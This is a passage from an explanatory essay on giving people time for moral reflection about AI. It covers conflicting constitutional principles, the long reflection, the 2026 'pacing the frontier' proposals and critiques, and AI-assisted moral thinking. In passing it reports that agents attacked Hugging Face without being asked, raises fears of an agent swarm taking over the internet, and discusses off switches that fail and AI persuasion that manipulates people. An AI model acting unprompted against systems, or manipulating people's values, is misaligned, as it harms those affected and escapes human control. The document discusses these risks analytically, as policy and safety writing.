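People can agree on two principles without agreeing on what to do when they conflict. Huang and colleagues started the voting with statements that included "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". Suppose 95 per cent of each group agree with it, and 95 per cent also agree that the AI should not cause suffering. Both statements would score 0.90 and enter the constitution.

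A user then wants a job done quickly. The sub-agents would finish it in one day with negative feedback and in three days without it. The votes don't show which principle should take priority, because they would look the same whether 80 per cent of people or only 20 per cent would put the user first. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, and wrote that choosing them in practice will need "much more human input and care".

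People may also give up a principle once they see what they would have to sacrifice to follow it. In the study of the self-driving car, eight of the nine participants considered the number of deaths and eight considered whether the pedestrians were obeying traffic rules, so at least seven considered both. These two factors conflict whenever the larger group is crossing illegally. One participant realised only after seeing more cases that other factors were needed to break ties.

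Developers can ask the overseer about the conflict directly. The crash scenarios present the conflict this way, because somebody is harmed whichever way the car goes. With the sub-agents, developers could ask how long a delay she would accept to avoid a 10 per cent chance of making a million of them suffer. If she says two days, and she weighs risks in proportion to their probability, she should accept a delay of about five hours to avoid a 1 per cent chance. If she says two days again, she may be expressing a general dislike of the idea rather than weighing the risk, and the developers should discuss it with her before they train on either answer.

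Settling trade-offs properly can take far longer than a 15-minute exercise. The Knight Institute essay describes how patients, doctors and other members of the public helped revise the American system for allocating donated kidneys. They had to balance considerations such as time on the waiting list, medical urgency and fairness to older people. Both doctors and patient groups praised the resulting ten-variable formula, but the process took 20 years.

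### Questions nobody asked in advance

Reflection before training can cover only the questions that somebody thinks to ask. If none of the recorded runs in a reflective dialogue includes a sub-agent, the overseer probably won't bring up sub-agents. The language model's suggestions reduce this risk somewhat, because they can include features that appear in none of the runs, such as how an agent treats the programs it creates.

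Experience is harder to supply. Klingefjord and colleagues warn that their graph may do poorly in situations very different from any people have faced, or where nobody has become wise. Women who had considered an abortion could contribute what they had learned from the experience, but nobody can describe being a sub-agent from experience.

Regular revision lets developers add questions they missed. But if a company reviews its constitution every January and the first request for sub-agents arrives in February, the system may work for eleven months from a text that doesn't mention sub-agents. Developers could also start a review whenever an important new kind of request appears, then retrain the model or give it the new text as an instruction.

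In the meantime, developers can tell the system to ask a human overseer about anything the text doesn't settle. If the text settles most matters, she has minutes rather than seconds for each question, as she does when agents ask only about irreversible actions.

But the system has to recognise which cases are unsettled. A measure of uncertainty like the one in the reflective dialogue could prompt it to ask, but only if it is in doubt. A system that reads "be as helpful to the user as possible" as permission to create the sub-agents might put the probability of approval at 0.97. Its uncertainty would be only 0.06, so it wouldn't ask.

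The text should therefore also list some actions that the system must always ask about first, however confident it is. Creating large numbers of new agents could be one of them. The overseer still couldn't decide in a few minutes whether software can suffer, but she could permit training with rewards alone until somebody has looked into the question.

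## Slowing AI development to leave time for reflection

Finding out whether software can suffer might take decades. An overseer who permits only rewards in the meantime protects the sub-agents in her own system. But other companies can keep using negative feedback, and whole industries may come to depend on it before anyone has an answer. Society gets more time for such questions only if AI development as a whole slows down or moral thinking speeds up.

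### Power before people are ready for it

AI systems that sincerely try to help could worsen the shortage of time for reflection. In his 2018 post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai extended his comparison of human and machine failures to people's values. Helpful systems could give people power so quickly, or choices so unfamiliar, that people's moral development can't keep up. Their values might then give "essentially random answers". Developers who trained AI on those answers would be training it on non-attitudes.

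A system could also do damage while trying to find out what people want. If it shows someone ten thousand descriptions of her future and keeps the one she likes best, she may like that one because of a quirk in her taste, just as the best-rated of 100 drafts scores highest partly because of rating error. Dai also worried about new options that some human motivations make irresistible, such as more addictive video games or social media, and about wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments, which an AI might write because someone asked for its honest help.

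New technology would cause some of this even without AI. Dai expected AI to make it much worse because, by default, AI would speed up such technologies more than it would speed up people's understanding of how to handle them.

The other neglected problem the post discusses is deliberate manipulation. In a world with many AI systems, some will serve other owners or nobody at all. The owners will have a strong incentive to shift other people's values in ways that benefit themselves, even if everyone else loses more than the owners gain.

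Dai thought it would be easier to manipulate people than to protect them from manipulation. A company that sells sub-agents can try 1,000 versions of a message and keep the one that leads the most people to support buying them. A regulator who wants to block only the manipulative versions has no similar measure of success, because it is unclear how to distinguish manipulation from useful information. People could avoid all outside contact, including with humans who might be repeating what an AI told them, but that would badly damage their moral development. Dai added that people who think their values are simple would have an advantage in this contest over people with complex values and moral doubts.

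The experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded canvassers and champion debaters support part of this, but persuading someone in one conversation is very different from replacing her values.

### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a much slower sequence in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level and keep it there. It would then spend a long period working out what kind of future would be best, before making any major irreversible change. Ord calls this period the long reflection and guessed that it would be worth spending centuries on. People would carry on with their lives and other projects in the meantime.

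William MacAskill, another philosopher, defended the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by comparing the time spent on a decision with the time its effects will last. People reasonably spend months choosing a career, and five minutes choosing where to have a two-hour dinner, which is about 4 per cent of the dinner's length. If civilisation could last a million years, 500 years of reflection would be only 0.05 per cent of that. MacAskill doubted that anything like the long reflection would happen, but treated it as an ideal to approximate.

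Real people would carry out a long reflection, so everyone could read their arguments, and developers could train systems on the conclusions they reached. This differs from defining an AI's goal by what hypothetical people would conclude on reflection.

### A century of change in a few years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that events may instead speed up, because AI systems that can do research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession about new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships, claims to resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. Legislatures, courts and treaty negotiations would still work at roughly human speed.

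If events had run ten times faster, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. The patients and doctors who took 20 years to revise the American system for allocating kidneys would have had two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people can't always leave such decisions to later, wiser AI systems, because some will have to be made before those systems exist.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar mismatch and compares AI with aviation. About one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, halving every seven and a half years. Everybody also recognised plane crashes as failures, whereas a society that mistreats software may see no comparable sign that something is wrong.

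Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and one of the three people who first proposed debate as a safety method. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to greet another tree. He wrote that in only four years, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

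### The proposals of 2026

In 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei did not sign it and still thinks it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

By 2026, many people at AI companies wanted development to slow down. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other AI developers backed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months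 a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

Amodei did not ask for a halt. By "pacing" he meant that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators confirm it. He set out three steps:

- Companies give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.
- Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
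- Those governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities and developers used that time for alignment.

Other laboratories welcomed the essay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same access for evaluators. Elon Musk backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but "the details need working through", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

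Governments were less receptive to a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. But the White House later issued an accord recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The companies also found it harder to agree than the first friendly messages suggested. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it was to get every leading developer to pace AI together.

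On 30 November both companies published more detailed plans. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would bar developers from using a much more capable new model to improve the next one until a waiting period had passed. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, this period would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. The agency would also set capability thresholds that no company could pass without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei proposed no values for them.

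Anthropic adopted a shorter, 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November until at least January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if a company broke it.

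### From fourteen days to several centuries

Critics replied within two days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the plan but thought that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised his earlier comparison of AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h. After reading about the 14 days, he changed that figure to 85, and he thinks the driver has to stop the car.

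| Proposal | Time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 14 days for each new frontier model |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | At least 6 weeks, once |
| The legal wait that Amodei suggests | 60 to 90 days for each much more capable model, extendable |
| What Amodei hopes pacing will gain in total | A year or two |
| What Lifland thinks safety requires | Many years |
| Ord's long reflection | Centuries |

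Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that full self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach the level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, less than three months. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year Amodei hopes for. Both totals are probably too high, because developers could keep using older models to improve the next one while they wait.

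Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further. Their bill, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. That would leave as much time for reflection as people wanted, as long as the law held and other countries followed it.

### What the companies want the time for

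The companies mainly want the time for technical work, which doesn't require anyone to consider what the finished systems should value. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants the time for better-run operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and more testing. His September essay mentions public deliberation in a single sentence. Safety research could continue during the proposed waiting period. Anthropic used its delay to move staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

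OpenAI came closer to raising a moral question when Sam Altman said that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, which he called "a very deep question" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). But the company did not suggest how society could decide.

The measure OpenAI favours for setting limits is perplexity, which tests how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the *i*-th word of a text the probability *pᵢ*, and the text has *N* words, then

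perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*].

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity may indicate when models are getting more capable, but it doesn't measure whether people are ready for what the models can do. OpenAI wants the limits to loosen as human abilities grow, but it proposed no way to measure that growth.

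OpenAI and Dai also disagree about what people need to be protected from. OpenAI wants AI to "maximize human empowerment". The danger in Dai's first problem comes from empowering people too fast, and it would remain even if every system were perfectly monitored and did exactly what its users asked.

Defenders of the companies' priorities can point to Ord, who also puts safety before reflection, because people who have lost control of their AI systems can't reflect for centuries and then act on the result. Safety work could therefore be the first step in Ord's plan, but nothing in the 2026 proposals ensures that reflection follows. Under them, a company may pass the threshold the day after it shows that its safeguards are adequate, even if nobody has thought about the sub-agents.

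Safety work may also use up all the time gained by slowing down. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* questions Amodei's premise that well-run companies and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If Lifland is right that alignment needs many more years, an extra year or two will leave no time for moral questions.

### Who would run the reflection

The economist Robin Hanson argued against the long reflection itself in 2021. He argued that preventing anyone from taking an irreversible step for centuries would require something like a single world government with the power to stop competition and major change everywhere. The people who ran it would get used to that power and might never declare the reflection finished, so a period meant to keep humanity's options open could permanently fix one set of values. Hanson also thought people learn more about how to live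 by trying things than by discussing them.

The cases above give some support to the second point. Hitchens changed his mind about waterboarding only when he underwent it, and the women who had considered an abortion added something to the moral graph that might not have emerged from discussion alone.

MacAskill's version partly answers the objection. He wants a world that explores moral ideas, with many different societies, experiments in governing them, and fairly free movement between them, so that people can leave the places that turn out badly. He accepts that such a world has to fix a few rules to keep everything else open, and calls this the lock-in paradox. A ban on permanently seizing power is one such rule.

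The more irreversible actions there are, the more enforcement the rules need. A treaty and some inspectors might be enough to enforce a ban on a dozen actions. But if any company with enough computers can create a billion sub-agents in an afternoon, someone has to watch every large computer in the world, which is close to what Hanson feared. An end date in the rules would help only if the people in charge could not extend it.

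### The price of a slower pace

Delay also leads to preventable deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means 6 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cause about 8 billion. A year's delay therefore prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. If, as Amodei claims, an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, the reduction would be far larger than that, unless the risk was already tiny.

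Nobody can do the same calculation for moral mistakes. Creating a billion sub-agents and training them through negative feedback might do enormous harm or none, depending on the answer to the question that people would use the extra time to study. The harm from delay also depends on what slows down, since a long reflection rules out irreversible steps and curing a disease is not usually one of them.

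Rivals may be a bigger obstacle, because a developer that slows down alone gains only as much time as it has in lead. If American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, they can wait nine months before China catches up, which is too short for a problem that takes five years to solve. Lifland concludes that a sufficient slowdown probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate very hard. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

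Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would combine pacing with export controls on advanced chips to China. These controls could lengthen the American lead, and so the time available for reflection, but they may also make an agreement harder to reach, judging by the reply in the Global Times. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for pacing to endanger the Western lead. Even if he is right, the lead would have to last decades to allow the kind of reflection Ord and MacAskill have in mind.

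### Time gained and nobody working on the question

A LessWrong post, *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI*, argues that gaining time does not make it less urgent to work on what a powerful AI should aim at. According to the post, nobody has a viable answer or a reliable way to tell a good goal from one that would be far worse than extinction if an AI achieved it. Proposals for gaining time may fail, and even if one succeeds, nobody knows how much time it will provide or how much the work requires.

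The post's main example is a version of Yudkowsky's Last Judge in which an extrapolated person holds the off switch. The switch might fail. Reckless people who are sure of their goal might remove it. Careful people might also disable it if it kept stopping the launch, they thought it was malfunctioning, and a rival was about to launch something worse.

Even a working switch could fail to stop a bad goal. Suppose the designers extrapolate a man called Steve, but misunderstand what a human mind is. The resulting mind is clever enough to realize that it did not really come from a human, and is so uncomfortable about overruling a human project that it approves the launch. The real Steve doesn't object because he has never noticed the flaw, and the AI doesn't object because the flawed procedure defines its goal.

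Requiring the extrapolated person to endorse the procedure that produced him doesn't solve this, and may make it worse. The requirement favours minds that would approve of any procedure that produced them. It also screens out minds that have noticed a flaw in the procedure, and the AI's goal may contain the same flaw.

The post does not oppose the veto, but compares it to a seatbelt, which helps a sensible driver and is extremely dangerous for one who thinks it protects against everything. A slowdown could give the same false comfort. If governments and companies believe that two extra years have dealt with the risk, they may see less reason to pay people to think about values.

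If researchers can divide the work, their number matters as much as the length of the slowdown. Suppose answering the question takes 400 person-years. In a two-year slowdown, 20 researchers would complete 40 of them, while 200 would complete all 400. But the experiments on factored cognition give little reason to expect that work on moral questions can be divided. If only one small group can work on a task at a time, the length of the slowdown matters more.

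One reply is that developers can settle the goal later, as long as people can still correct their systems. The post's partial answer is that the people who work out how to give an AI a chosen goal may not be the ones who choose the goal or decide when to launch. If someone in a hurry makes these decisions, they can only use values that other people have already worked out.

### Using AI to speed up moral thinking

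People could also use AI to shorten the work of reflection. An AI assistant can collect the published arguments about whether software suffers, check a position for contradictions, or point out cases its defenders have overlooked. The mediator that helped British groups write joint statements did a small part of this in 15 minutes. One researcher who discussed Dai's ideas with him wanted developers to build systems that advance people's philosophical abilities more than their technological ones. People could then work out what they care about before they irreversibly change their surroundings.

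The same researcher expected AI to become better than people at philosophy eventually, but thought it very hard to build a system that would surpass thousands of years of human effort and get everything right. Dai replied that those thousands of years are a tiny fraction of the thinking computers could do, and that a system can improve on human performance without being completely correct. He was pessimistic instead because he thought somebody would probably build an unsafe AI before researchers had worked these methods out.

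AI may also speed up technology more than ethics, because developers can train a model on code by running tests and on mathematics by checking proofs, but they have no similar way to check answers to moral questions. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, but nobody has a comparable measurement for moral philosophy.

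If AI makes technology advance ten times as fast as before and moral thinking twice as fast, five years will bring 50 years' worth of technology and 10 years' worth of moral thought. If slowing AI development limits technology to four times its old speed, while people keep using existing models to help them think, the same five years will bring 20 years' worth of technology and still 10 years' worth of moral thought. Slowing development and using AI for moral reflection therefore work better together. A rule that banned the use of new models for philosophy, and not only for capability research, would lose part of the benefit.

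The assistants may also mislead people. A model that can explain a difficult moral argument clearly can also make a bad one sound convincing, and the company that supplies it may also sell the sub-agents. Researchers could measure part of this danger by planting flawed arguments among sound ones, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among harmless ones, and counting how many of the flawed ones people catch with and without the assistant. But researchers could plant only flaws that somebody has already recognised, so a good result would be weak evidence that people would catch a mistake that everyone still makes.
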